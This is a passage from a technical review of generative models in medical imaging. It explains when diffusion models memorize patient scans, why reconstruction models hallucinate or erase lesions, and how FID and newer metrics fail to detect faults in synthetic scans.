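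At a noise level of 10, the same input gives 4.5, a blend of the two patients. Because the noise shrinks during sampling, the output begins as a blend and settles on one patient as the weights become more unequal. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that, in the limit of infinitely many sampling steps, the ideal denoiser always reproduces a training image. The argument also covers latent diffusion models, where the finished code is the code of a training scan and the decoder turns it into that patient's scan, minus the detail lost in compression.

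No hospital can collect enough scans to stop the ideal denoiser from copying them. According to *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025), it avoids copying only if the number of training images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. With just 10 brightness levels, two pixels can form 100 different images, and 100 pixels can form $10^{100}$.

### What stops real models short of copying

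Most diffusion models produce new images, so they must fall short of the ideal denoiser in some useful way. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, sort the proposed explanations into three groups: the network is too small for the data, training steers the network away from copying, or the architecture favours other solutions.

Bonnaire and colleagues tested the first two on greyscale pictures of faces, 32 × 32 pixels in size. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 faces and counted an output as memorized if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. With a network of 4 million parameters, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of faces. Copies began to appear after roughly 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000 steps for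 1,000 faces and 3 million for 10,000. Larger training sets therefore gave the model a longer period in which it made good images without copying. Doubling the network's width halved both the number of steps before quality levelled off and the number before copying began.

Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the function that the network has to learn. The ideal denoiser changes smoothly over most inputs and abruptly between neighbouring training images, like the switch from patient 0 to patient 10 in the example. Networks learn smooth patterns first, and the abrupt part, which contains the copies, takes longer to learn when there are more images. The delay persisted when every training step used the whole data set, so differences in how often each image was used do not explain it. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) independently found that the training time before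 memorization begins grows about linearly with the size of the training set, and it also recommends stopping training early.

If the training set is large enough relative to the network, the network cannot represent all the abrupt changes, and Bonnaire and colleagues conclude that it will not memorize however long it trains. Large learning rates also help prevent memorization, according to work that Marion and Wu review, because training with large steps cannot settle into such a sharp solution. Architecture also matters. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) describes a theory in which each pixel can use only its local neighbourhood. Different parts of an output can then draw on different training images, which makes the whole image new, although a distinctive lesion might still be a copy.

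Marion and Wu consider the question of why large models don't memorize "largely resolved", and credit early stopping and large data sets. That is less reassuring for medicine, where most studies train on several hundred samples at most, as Ibrahim and colleagues reported. By Bonnaire's figures, the safe period disappears at around 330 images. That number comes from tiny pictures of faces and would differ for scans, but a hospital with only a few hundred scans is in the range where memorization is more likely.

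Stopping early also requires knowing when to stop. In Bonnaire's experiments, the loss on held-out images began to rise before copies appeared, so a hospital that keeps some scans out of training would get a warning. FID does not provide this warning. Marion and Wu trained models on everyday photographs and measured FID against the training images and against unseen ones. The two values stayed almost equal even as the models went from producing new images to copying. This makes sense because a set of perfect copies has the same overall statistics as the training set, which resembles any other sample from the same source.

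A model's outputs can also be biased towards its training data without reproducing any of it. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) found that outputs became closer to training images, relative to unseen ones, with longer training and larger models. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, Pavlova and Wei (2025) studied the effect on denoising, the task for which hospitals might use such a model. They trained one model on 100 faces and another on 100,000, then gave each slightly noisy faces to clean up. The model trained on 100 faces restored those faces almost perfectly but moved unseen faces further from the clean originals. A third model, trained on 10 faces, appeared to turn unseen faces into training faces. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a denoised scan of one patient that shows another patient's anatomy.

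Even the model trained on 100,000 faces made images slightly worse when the added noise was very faint. Pavlova and Wei also compared two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces. The directions in which they changed an image agreed closely at high noise, but at the lowest noise level their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was only 0.55. The models had learned the same broad structure of a face but different fine detail, which in a scan may include the lesion.

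### Why image-to-image models invent or erase

An image-to-image model starts from data about a real patient, but several images can fit the same measurement $y = Ax$, where $x$ is again the true image and noise is ignored. The null space of $A$ is the set of all changes $z$ for which $Az = 0$. Adding such a change to the true image leaves the measurement the same, since $A(x + z) = Ax$. A simple fast MRI scan skips many of the spatial frequencies that make up an image, so its null space contains every pattern built only from the skipped frequencies.

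The smallest useful example has two pixels and a scanner that measures only their sum. Healthy tissue is (5, 5) and a lesion is (9, 1), so both give $y = 10$. Their difference, (4, −4), lies in the null space, so the measurement cannot distinguish them. That leaves only the prior, meaning how common each image was in the training data. If 1% of training patients had the lesion, a perfectly trained generator that samples from the images consistent with $y$ will show the lesion in 1% of its samples, whether or not the patient has one.

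Among 10,000 such patients, 100 have the lesion. With one sample per patient, the model erases the lesion in 99 of those 100, on average, and adds a lesion to 99 of the 9,900 healthy patients. Its outputs therefore contain the right number of lesions on average, but only about one is in a patient who has it.

Drawing several samples per patient could in principle reveal the uncertainty, but if only 1% of samples show a lesion, a set of 20 will all look healthy 82% of the time. The proportion of samples with a lesion is also accurate only if the prior is. If the model is used at a cancer centre where 20% of patients have the lesion, it will still appear in only 1% of samples.

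Two different images more often give almost the same measurements than identical ones. In *The troublesome kernel* ("kernel" is another name for the null space), Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) showed why this makes accurate networks unstable. Suppose the scanner is slightly more sensitive to the first pixel, and records 1.001 times its value plus the second. Healthy tissue now gives 10.005 and the lesion 10.009. A network can learn to get both right, but only by switching its answer when the measurement changes by 0.004, and noise of that size will make it add or remove a lesion. This result does not depend on the network's architecture. They also proved that small variations on a harmful disturbance are harmful too, and that under reasonable models of random noise such disturbances occur with a probability above zero.

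Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, turned this argument into a testable definition. A model hallucinates a detail if, given the measurement of a patient without that detail, it produces a realistic image that contains it, and does so consistently over a range of noise. The detail can be an addition or a removal. They define the diameter as the greatest distance between any two realistic images that fit the same measurement to within the noise. If a model's output is realistic and agrees with the measurement, no hallucinated detail can be larger than the diameter. But a model that also gives nearly the same output every time must hallucinate details of up to half the diameter for some patient.

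In the two-pixel example, the diameter is the distance between (5, 5) and (9, 1), about 5.7. Any single answer is at least 2.8 away from one of them, and the midpoint (7, 3) is 2.8 from both. This limit applies to every reconstruction method, including older ones that use no neural network. Only a better measurement, or reliable knowledge that rules out one of the images, can lower it.

Iagaru and colleagues tested whether clinically relevant details can be hidden this way. They used brain scans from fastMRI, a public collection of raw MRI data, and simulated a scan eight times faster than normal. They took an abnormality from one patient, kept only the part that the fast scan did not measure, and blended it into another patient's image. A pineal cyst, a fluid-filled sac near the centre of the brain, still looked realistic after this process, but the reconstruction network, a U-Net, erased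 it completely. The fast scan captured much of a mass taken from another patient's scan, so no model whose output matches the measurements could have invented that mass from the healthy patient's data. Whether a lesion can vanish therefore depends on its shape and on which data the scanner skips, and researchers can check both before they train a model.

### Realism against accuracy

A model that must give one answer for a measurement of 10 could output the average of the possible images, weighted 99% healthy and 1% lesion, which is (5.04, 4.96). It could also always output healthy tissue, or sample one of the possible images.

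| Model | Output for a sum of 10 | Mean squared error | Lesions shown in 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (5.04, 4.96) | 0.158 | 0 |
| Always healthy | (5, 5) | 0.160 | 0 |
| Sampling | (5, 5) or (9, 1) | 0.317 | 100, of which 1 is correct |

The average has the lowest error, but no real patient looks like it. In a full-sized scan, the average would be blurry, like the images from a VAE. Sampling gives a set of images that nobody could distinguish from real ones, but its error is twice as large.

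Blau and Michaeli (2018), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that this conflict is general. They defined distortion as the average difference $\Delta$ between the restored image $\hat{X}$ and the true one $X$, and realism as the distance $d$ between the distributions of restored and real images. The best realism possible at a distortion of at most $D$ is

$$P(D) = \min_{\hat{X}} \; d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, \hat{X})] \le D$$

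A lower $P$ means more realistic images. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* proves that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows, so a stricter limit on error can worsen realism but never improve it. The theorem holds for every measure of distortion, including PSNR and SSIM, although the paper reports a milder conflict for measures that capture the meaning of an image. The curve is steepest where distortion is lowest. The table follows this pattern, because switching from the average to "always healthy" barely reduces accuracy and makes 99% of the outputs perfectly realistic.

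The theorem means that a developer cannot make an image both as sharp and as accurate as possible. If a model's scans look as crisp as full-quality ones but come from much less data, some of their detail is guesswork. Choosing the model with the lowest error isn't safe either, because a model that always shows healthy anatomy has half the error of one that samples, but misses every lesion.

### When the training data has a different disease rate

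Some image-to-image models, such as CycleGAN, can learn to convert one type of MRI into another from unpaired scans, meaning two unrelated sets of images. The discriminator checks whether the outputs as a whole resemble the target set, including how many show tumours. Suppose half of the source patients have tumours but only 10% of the target images show them. To match the target perfectly, the model has to erase tumours from the images of at least 40 of every 100 source patients. If 90% of the target images show tumours, it has to add them to at least 40. Equal rates don't guarantee safety, because a model could move tumours from some patients' images to others' and still match the total.

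To guard against this, CycleGAN uses a second network to convert the output back, and training penalizes any difference from the original. This safeguard is weak because the first network can hide faint traces of the tumour in an image that looks healthy, and the second can use those traces to restore the tumour.

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested the effect by converting brain images from FLAIR, an MRI setting that makes many lesions bright, to T1-weighted MRI. They trained three kinds of model 11 times each, varying the share of tumour images in the target data from 0% to 100%. They then converted 300 unseen slices, 53% of them with tumours, and used a classifier to count tumours in the results.

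With CycleGAN, the share of outputs classified as having a tumour rose with the share in the target data. That share was steadier with a conditional GAN, which trains on matched pairs, though its pixel errors still varied with the mix of tumour and healthy images. The third model had no discriminator and minimized the average absolute difference from the correct pixels. It was the least biased, and failed badly only when its training data contained no tumours. It still worked when every training image had a tumour, probably because those slices also contain plenty of healthy tissue.

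Cohen's team called their opening example, in which CycleGANs "cure" and "cause" cancer, a caricature. The scans came from a synthetic data set, no doctor read the results, and the classifier was right only 80% of the time, so the test could not have measured a small bias, but it does confirm the direction of the effect. The team advised against showing such images to doctors for diagnosis, but did not object to using them to train other models.

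Paired training reduces the problem but does not remove it. The two-pixel generator learned from perfectly matched scans, yet its 1% still came from the training population.

### Why processing adds no diagnostic information

An enhanced image cannot contain more information about a patient's disease than the original, though it often looks as though it does. Let $D$ be the disease, $y$ the measurement and $\hat{x}$ the processed image, which the model computes from $y$, perhaps with some random noise unrelated to the patient. An ideal observer is a hypothetical reader who knows all the relevant probabilities and makes the best possible decision from the data. Given $y$, this observer could run the model and make any decision that could be made from $\hat{x}$, so the best decision from $\hat{x}$ cannot be better than the best decision from $y$. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing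 inequality, $I(D; \hat{x}) \le I(D; y)$, where $I$ measures how much information one quantity provides about another.

In the two-pixel case, an ideal observer who sees a measurement of 10 puts the probability of a lesion at 1%. If the model then outputs (9, 1), which shows a clear lesion, the probability is still 1%, but a radiologist who sees only the output would think a lesion far more likely.

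The usual reply is that radiologists are not ideal observers. They can't read raw MRI data, and noise can hide a faint lesion from them even when the data contains enough evidence to detect it. Processing can therefore help them find information that was already there. It still cannot recover a lesion that left no trace in the measurement, as Friedrich and colleagues noted of converting MRI to CT. The inequality can't determine whether the help to radiologists outweighs the misleading detail, because that depends on how people read the images.

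### Attempts to provoke and detect hallucinations

Measuring hallucinations requires examples with reliable labels. For *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) asked two experts to mark hallucinated regions in 50 images, but they agreed poorly (κ = 0.30). The team therefore created hallucinations on purpose.

The researchers distinguished two types of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the measurement. If the measurement is the sum of two values and equals 10, an output of (9, 5) is intrinsic. An extrinsic hallucination agrees with the measurement but is still wrong, like (9, 1) for a healthy patient. The researchers degraded 1,450 high-quality brain MRI slices to resemble scans from a cheap low-field machine, then used a diffusion model to restore each slice three times: once normally, once with intrinsic hallucinations and once with extrinsic ones. To create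 the hallucinations, they pushed chosen patches away from the measurement or the true image during sampling, while the diffusion model kept the result plausible. Tissue maps of the altered patches overlapped much less with the truth than those of normal restorations (0.36 against 0.86, where 1 is identical). Yet two experts who tried to pick out the altered images were right only 50.5% of the time.

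The team used the resulting 4,350 images to test existing scores and two new tools. The first, SHAFE, compares features of the restored and true images patch by patch and gives the worst patches the most weight. The second, a detector network, needs only the restored image and the measurement. The team also tested all of these on 300 hand-labelled outputs of ordinary restoration models. An AUC of 0.5 means a score or tool does no better than guessing.

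| Method | Needs the true image | Intrinsic AUC | Extrinsic AUC | Ordinary outputs AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Yes | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | Yes | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| SSIM at several scales | Yes | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| SHAFE, best version for ordinary outputs | Yes | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Detector network | No | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Multi-scale SSIM was usually higher for images with extrinsic hallucinations than for the normal restorations. The detector's 0.77 on the same type looks surprisingly good, given that these errors agree with the measurement. It was probably detecting anatomy that looked slightly unusual, or traces of how the team had made the errors. The null-space argument implies that no detector could use the measurement to reject a hallucination that looks exactly like ordinary anatomy. The 0.73 on ordinary outputs is more relevant to practice, though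 it depends on the kind of human labelling that had proved unreliable.

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, searched for tiny changes to scanner data that would make a network draw a short white line in the middle of a fastMRI brain or knee image. The changes were practically invisible, with an average PSNR of at least 50 decibels between the original and altered inputs. The damage varied by network. On brain scans from multi-coil machines, the average SSIM between the reconstructions before and after the change was 0.68 for a U-Net but 0.98 for VarNet, which checks its result against the measurement during reconstruction. Distortions often spread well beyond the line, and some resembled nonexistent brain folds.

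Buğday and colleagues then tried to detect the altered scans by comparing each reconstruction with one from a classical method. PSNR, SSIM and a third error measure had almost the same distributions for altered and unaltered scans, so no threshold could separate them reliably. They conclude that ordinary noise could easily cause hallucinations too, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They used 150 rounds of adjustment to search for the most harmful change, which random noise is unlikely to produce. They also acknowledge that earlier studies disagree about whether neural networks are less stable than classical methods.

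A third approach marks the regions of an image where a model is unreliable. In *CHEM*, Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) split images into wavelets, which are small patterns of different sizes and directions, and used calibration images with known truth to put an interval around each wavelet's value. With a 90% coverage target and 999 calibration images, the true value falls outside a given interval between 9.9% and 10% of the time. The hallucination score measures how far the true value falls outside the interval. Li and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy can have different hallucination scores, so the score provides information that an error measure doesn't.

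However, they tested it on images of galaxies and everyday photographs. Calculating the score requires the true image, so a hospital could use it to help choose a model but not to flag an error in a new patient's scan. The guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images, which may not be true with a new scanner. It holds only on average across images, so a model could meet it and still miss every rare tumour.

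### How often the failures occur

None of the theorems shows how often a model will copy a patient or invent anatomy. The copying argument assumes a denoiser trained to completion, which no one does in practice, so only an audit can establish how many patients a real model reproduces. Gottschling and colleagues proved that random noise can be harmful, but not how often it is. In one demonstration, they drew 100 random noise patterns and picked by eye the one that caused the worst artefact.

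Calculating the diameter for real patients is also hard, because it requires the set of all realistic images. Iagaru and colleagues searched more than 16,500 fastMRI slices for two that would be indistinguishable in an eightfold faster scan, and found none. Such pairs may still exist, since 16,500 slices cover very little of human anatomy, but the team had to construct its own. They made 2,000 pairs by swapping the ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the middle of the brain, between scans, and kept 1,686 after quality checks. The network's worst errors were of the same order of magnitude as the theoretical minimum, though usually above it. This supports the theory's estimate of how large the errors are, but doesn't show how many patients have anatomy that would trigger them.

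Clinical scans offer some protection that the equations don't include. A second measurement of the first pixel alone would settle the two-pixel case, and a brain MRI usually includes several sequences, each with its own blind spots. Iagaru and colleagues quote a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning method for reconstructing fast MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the fast sequences, but 84.8% contained new artefacts. In two patients, the artefacts looked like possible disease, but the other sequences ruled out a lesion. The 84.8% covers artefacts of every kind, and some may have come from the faster scanning rather than the network, so it is not a hallucination rate. To measure that rate, researchers would need to discard part of the data from complete scans and count the lesions that a model adds or removes when it fills in the missing data.

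## Image-quality scores tested on simulated and deliberately damaged images

FID can rise less when a generator leaves out every tumour than when it makes every scan slightly too bright. For a single feature, the score is $(\mu_r - \mu_s)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_s)^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $r$ and $s$ stand for real and synthetic images. If the feature is 1 for a scan with a tumour and 0 for any other, and 2% of real patients have a tumour, the real images have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Images from a generator that never draws a tumour have 0 for both, so the FID is 0.02² + 0.14² = 0.02. If the generator left out only half of the tumours, the FID would be less than 0.002. For a brightness feature with a standard deviation of 1 in both sets, synthetic scans that are too bright by 0.5 on average have an FID of 0.5² = 0.25, more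 than 12 times the FID for leaving out every tumour. Researchers can correct the brightness afterwards, but a classifier trained on images without tumours would have none to learn from.

The result depends on how the features are scaled. Multiplying a feature by 10 multiplies its contribution by 100, so if the tumour feature ran from 0 to 10, losing the tumours would add 2 to the score instead of 0.02. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the real images would raise the contribution of the lost tumours to 1.02 and leave that of the brightness shift at 0.25. Standard FID instead uses the scales that its feature extractor learned, and the usual extractor, Inception, was trained to classify everyday photographs. It may have no feature that responds to tumours, in which case losing them all adds nothing to the score.

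Nobody knows how many faults an ordinary generator's images contain, so a good score could mean that the images are good or that the score misses their faults. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by testing the score on images whose properties they know. They either simulate images with statistics they have chosen or damage real scans in a controlled way. If they blur every tumour and the score stays the same, the score is insensitive to that damage.

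### Simulated breasts with known statistics

Deshpande, Kelkar and colleagues (2024), in *Report on the AAPM Grand Challenge on deep generative modeling*, describe a contest that the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) held in 2023. The organisers made about 108,000 training images by slicing virtual breasts from VICTRE, a simulator already used to replicate a real clinical trial. They kept four tissues (fat, gland, skin and ligaments) and drew the grey levels of each from a chosen distribution. The data contained four breast types, from fatty to dense, in the ratio 1:4:4:1, but the organisers didn't tell the entrants this.

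Each entrant's model generated 10,000 images. The organisers excluded entries with an FID above 30 or with copies of training images, then measured more than 3,400 features in each remaining image, such as its texture, the shapes of its tissue regions and the branching of its ligaments. They reduced these features to 10 numbers per image and calculated the distances between random pairs of real images, and between random pairs of one real and one generated image. If a generator has learned the real images' statistics, the two sets of distances have the same distribution, so the organisers ranked the entries by the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

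Nine of the 12 entrants passed the first stage. The winner used a conditional latent diffusion model, and the joint runners-up used a GAN followed by a second network that increased the resolution. FID was useful for removing three entries with obviously unrealistic images, but among the remaining nine, the ranking by FID correlated poorly with the final ranking.

The rankings also differed among the more detailed features. The overall winner came first for tissue shape and ligament structure but eighth for texture, where one of the runners-up came first. The entry in seventh place overall was second for tissue shape. The final ranking weighted all features equally, but a researcher with a particular task in mind would have good reason to weight them differently.

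A model could also get the totals right and still make serious errors. One runner-up generated the four breast types in exactly the right proportions, yet its coverage of fatty breasts was 0.0. Coverage is the share of real images that have a generated image close to them in feature space, so the model's fatty breasts didn't resemble real ones. Deshpande and colleagues caution that such figures may exaggerate the failure because their software recognized tissues by grey level. A model that produced the right shapes in slightly wrong shades could therefore score badly on shape as well.

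In an earlier study summarized in the challenge report, Kelkar and colleagues trained GANs on simulated images with known statistics. The generated images looked good and reproduced some basic statistics accurately, but got others wrong. *M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) describes the same result as a favourable FID with incorrect statistics within individual images.

FID can miss such errors even if its features measure the right thing, because it uses only means and covariances. Suppose half of real breasts are 30% fat and half are 70% fat, so the mean is 50% and the standard deviation is 20 percentage points. A generator that spreads its breasts evenly between about 15% and 85% fat has the same mean and standard deviation, so the FID for this feature is 0, even though almost none of the generated breasts are 30% or 70% fat.

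### Damaged brain scans

Simulated breasts are much simpler than real ones, and the AAPM organisers don't claim that their features capture everything a diagnosis needs. In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) used real brain scans, taking tumour MRIs from BraTS and images of the brain's arteries from IXI, another public collection. They damaged copies of the scans and calculated FID and more than a dozen other scores that need no matching reference image.

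They also ran existing segmentation networks on the damaged scans to see whether the damage affected a practical task. Another network predicted the Dice score of each outline from the outline and the image. They used predicted scores because they also planned to test generated images, which have no reference outline. The table shows the predicted Dice at the strongest level of each kind of damage.

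| Damage | Effect on FID | Dice before | Dice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred tumour edges | Negligible | 0.948 | 0.845 |
| Altered brightness inside tumours | Negligible | 0.948 | 0.881 |
| Gaussian noise | Worse | 0.907 | 0.799 |
| Rician noise, the kind typical of MRI | Worse | 0.907 | 0.451 |
| 45% of images replaced with training images | Better | 0.907 | 0.909 |
| 45% duplicates within the set | Little change | 0.907 | 0.912 |
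| Rarest arterial anatomy removed | Better | 0.907 | 0.904 |

Nearly all the scores, including FID, were insensitive to the changes in the tumours. This is a serious weakness because surgeons and radiotherapy planners need to know where a tumour ends. The blur affected a small part of each image, so it probably had little effect on features that summarize the whole image.

FID improved (fell) when Deo and colleagues replaced scans with copies from a hypothetical training set, which directly demonstrates the danger that theory predicts. Another score, which estimates how many images are authentic, fell sharply at the same time. They therefore suggest reading the two scores together and treating a fall in both as a warning.

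The improvement after removing the scans with the rarest anatomy (a missing artery, seen in about 20% of all scans) is harder to explain. Removing a group should make the two distributions less alike, as removing the tumours did in the worked example. Other differences between the remaining scans and the reference set probably outweighed this effect. A developer who relied on FID would have concluded that the less varied data were better.

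The segmentation test's result hardly changed when nearly half the images were copies or when an anatomy was missing, because a network can outline each scan well whatever other scans are in the set. A good result on one task therefore can't replace a check for variety or copying.

Deo and colleagues then applied the same measures to images from trained generators. On the artery images, a GAN scored better than a VAE on several distance measures, but its predicted Dice was lower, at 0.67 compared with 0.86 for the VAE. A latent diffusion model reached 0.91. This disagreement is a reason not to choose a generator by FID alone, but it doesn't show that the VAE was better. The network that predicted Dice was trained on real images, so its predictions may be less reliable on GAN images with unfamiliar errors.

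### What changes with the feature extractor

In *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis*, Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of this test on lung CTs and chest X-rays. They changed brightness and contrast, added blur and noise, enlarged or shrank organs, repeated slices, removed groups of patients, and inserted duplicates and copies. They applied most faults at four levels of severity. Including undamaged controls, they tested 233 settings.

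They also took more care over what counts as detection. Scores vary between any two sets of real patients, so a small change after damage may be chance. The team kept the reference patients separate from those whose scans they damaged, and in the main tests they repeated each comparison on 20 random selections. A score detected a fault only if it met three conditions:

- The median change was in the expected direction.
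- The 95% interval around that change lay above zero.
- The change was larger than nearly all the variation between sets of undamaged scans.

No score detected every fault. Missing groups of patients were hard to detect in both CTs and X-rays. None of the general scores reliably detected copies, though a detector designed for that purpose found exact copies.

The researchers then kept the formulas the same and switched the feature extractor. This changed whether a score detected a fault, or the mildest level at which it did, in 105 of 279 comparisons on CTs (38%) and 107 of 176 on X-rays (61%). The switch mostly affected whether a score detected the fault at all on CTs, and how severe the fault had to be for detection on X-rays. "FID" scores from two papers may therefore measure quite different things if the papers used different feature extractors.

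Extractors trained on medical scans were not always better than those trained on everyday photographs. On X-rays, the medical extractor RadImageNet detected brightness changes earlier, but one trained on photographs was more sensitive to blur, missing groups and distorted anatomy. Nishankar and colleagues cite a study by Woodland and colleagues that compared 16 generators across four types of medical image. In that study, rankings from extractors trained on photographs agreed more closely with expert judgment than rankings from extractors trained on RadImageNet's images.

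On CTs, an extractor called CT-FM detected brightness shifts more often than one called MedicalNet. Some of this difference may come from how the images were prepared rather than from what the networks had learned. The software rescaled each scan to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before passing it to MedicalNet, but not before passing it to CT-FM. This rescaling removes most of any uniform shift in brightness, leaving little for any network to detect.

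Seyfarth and colleagues also tested whether a second score helps to predict how severe a fault is. For missing groups in CTs, FID alone had an $R^2$ of −0.10, which is worse than always guessing the average severity. $R^2$ rose to 0.73 when they added a measure of how spread out the images are. For brightness changes, adding the average density of the left lung raised $R^2$ from 0.12 to 0.90. These examples are optimistic because the researchers picked them after looking through 924 comparisons, but they suggest that a simple measurement of anatomy can reveal what FID misses if someone knows which measurement to take.

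### The best autoencoder and the best FID

Before training the generator, developers of latent diffusion models usually choose the autoencoder that reconstructs real scans most accurately. Seyfarth and colleagues tested whether this choice leads to the best generated images. They trained 27 autoencoders for CT and 24 for X-rays, varying how strongly each compressed the image, then trained a separate diffusion model on each. Five measures of reconstruction quality ranked the autoencoders almost identically. The table compares two pipelines, the one with the best reconstruction and the one with the lowest FID.

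| | CT, best reconstruction | CT, lowest FID | X-ray, best reconstruction | X-ray, lowest FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression along each side | 4× | 16× | 4× | 16× |
| Average reconstruction error | 0.0174 | 0.0432 | 0.0096 | 0.0197 |
| FID | 0.0999 | 0.0070 | 0.5174 | 0.4379 |
| Rank by FID | 22 of 27 | 1 of 27 | 3 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Detected copies | 374 of 800 | 625 of 800 | 369 of 5,000 | 672 of 5,000 |

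The CT autoencoder that led to the lowest FID ranked 25th for reconstruction accuracy. Its error was more than twice that of the most accurate autoencoder, which ranked 22nd by FID. Seyfarth and colleagues suggest that stronger compression discards detail but may leave the diffusion model with a simpler distribution to learn. When they replaced the diffusion model's U-Net with a transformer, autoencoders with 8× compression gave the lowest FID, so the best autoencoder also depends on the generator.

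MedicalNet, the network used to compute FID, works on scans reduced to 112 voxels along each side, while the originals measured 512 × 512 × 256. Much of the fine detail that a 16× autoencoder loses would disappear in this reduction anyway, so losing it can hardly worsen the FID. A radiologist looking for a small nodule would use the full-sized scan, so these scores don't show that hospitals should prefer stronger compression.

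The CT pipeline with the best FID looks worse on other measures too. It produced 625 detected copies among 800 generated scans, compared with 374 for the pipeline with the best reconstruction. Seyfarth and colleagues also used a medical vision–language model to score the scans for 18 abnormalities. For 12 of them, the best-reconstruction pipeline's scores were closer to those of real scans. These scores are a rough guide because they come from another model rather than a diagnosis.

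The exact ranks are less certain than the mismatch. The team trained each pipeline only once, so a second run might change the order, and the CT reference set contained only 49 scans. When they recalculated FID against the 800 training scans, some pipelines changed rank, but the same three stayed at the top. On X-rays the mismatch was much smaller, and two feature extractors gave the lowest FID to different pipelines.

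### Proposed replacements

The Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD), which Konz and colleagues introduced, uses the same formula as FID but replaces the neural network's features with radiomic ones. These are standardized measures of brightness and texture, such as how often two neighbouring pixels have similar grey levels. The version that Seyfarth and colleagues used first divides each feature by its spread in the real images. This prevents a feature from dominating only because of its units, as happened with the tumour and brightness features in the worked example. This scaling can't help if no feature responds to the tumours.

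According to Nishankar and colleagues, Konz's team found that FRD outperformed FID on several tasks, stayed stable with few images and agreed well with radiologists' ratings of quality. In the autoencoder study, FRD agreed with FID on X-rays but contradicted it on CT, where FRD was about 1.6 times larger for the pipeline with the lowest FID than for the one with the best reconstruction. Nobody knows the correct order of these pipelines, so the result can't establish which score was right. FRD also summarizes texture over the whole image, so a small lesion may have little effect on it.

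M3-Score, the proposal by Nishankar and colleagues, reports three numbers instead of one. All three use RadioDINO, a network trained on about 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images. The first number, fidelity, compares average similarities:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = K_{rr} + K_{ss} - 2K_{rs}$$

Here $K_{rr}$ is the average similarity between two real images, $K_{ss}$ between two synthetic images, and $K_{rs}$ between a real image and a synthetic one. If the averages are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the result is 0.3. If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages should be equal and the result is about 0. The formula doesn't reduce the features to means and covariances, so in principle it could detect the breasts with unrealistic fat content that FID misses.

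The second number, coverage, is the share of real images that have a synthetic image at least as close as their fifth-nearest real neighbour. The third, memorization, is the share of synthetic images that are closer to a real image than real images typically are to each other.

Nishankar and colleagues tested the score on brain MRI. Scans of new real patients had a fidelity distance of 0 and covered 97% of the reference set. Images from a diffusion model had a distance of 0.073 but covered only 38%. (The paper's abstract attributes the second pair of figures to real scans, but its results table lists them under the diffusion model.) Fidelity alone would not have shown how little of the real variety the model reproduced.

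M3-Score also depends far less than FID on the number of images. With the same generator, the average FID fell from 169.5 with 25 images to 67.3 with 500, while the average M3 distance stayed between 0.072 and 0.075. FIDs from studies with different numbers of images are therefore not comparable. A similar score based on a general-purpose network was just as stable as M3-Score, so the improvement comes from the formula and not the medical network.

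The tests on damaged scans gave mixed results. The researchers added noise either to a tumour or to a healthy region of the same size and shape. M3's fidelity distance rose 1.4 to 1.8 times as much for noise in the tumour as for noise in the healthy region, whereas the same formula with Inception features responded about equally to both. However, M3 didn't respond until the noise had a standard deviation of 45 on a scale of 0 to 255. That is heavy noise, and a generator's errors could be much fainter.

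In a cruder test, the researchers placed a black square of 64 × 64 pixels in the middle of every real scan. The fidelity distance was 0.044, better than the 0.073 for the diffusion model's intact images. By FID, the damaged scans were worse, at 213 compared with 68 for the diffusion model. Nishankar and colleagues interpret this as evidence that M3 is robust to artefacts unrelated to disease. But a scan with the middle of the brain blacked out is useless for many diagnoses, and if such a scan can score better than a complete image, the score needs to be used alongside another check.

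The fidelity and coverage scores also improve when generated images copy real ones. After the team replaced half of the generated images with near-copies of real ones, the distance fell from 0.073 to 0.017 and coverage rose from 38% to 98%. The memorization rate correctly rose to 51%, but it is hard to interpret. Because of how the threshold is defined, scans of new patients had a rate of 48%, and a perfect generator would have the same rate. The diffusion model's rate of 1% may therefore mean that its images were less realistic, rather than safer to share.

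Nishankar and colleagues tested coverage by removing up to 80% of the generated images, and it fell from 38% to 15%. This test is weaker than it first appears, because removing generated images can't raise coverage, whose neighbourhoods depend only on the real scans. They also removed images at random rather than removing, for example, every image with a rare tumour, so the experiment doesn't establish that coverage would detect a missing disease.

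The same experiment exposed a flaw in recall, an older measure of variety that draws its neighbourhoods around the generated images. With fewer images left, the gaps between them grew, so the neighbourhoods expanded and recall rose from 0.09 to 0.31. Deo and colleagues had recommended recall as a possible sign of missing groups, so anyone who follows that advice should keep the number of images fixed. The M3 paper didn't compare its score with FRD, so it doesn't show which of the two replacements works better.

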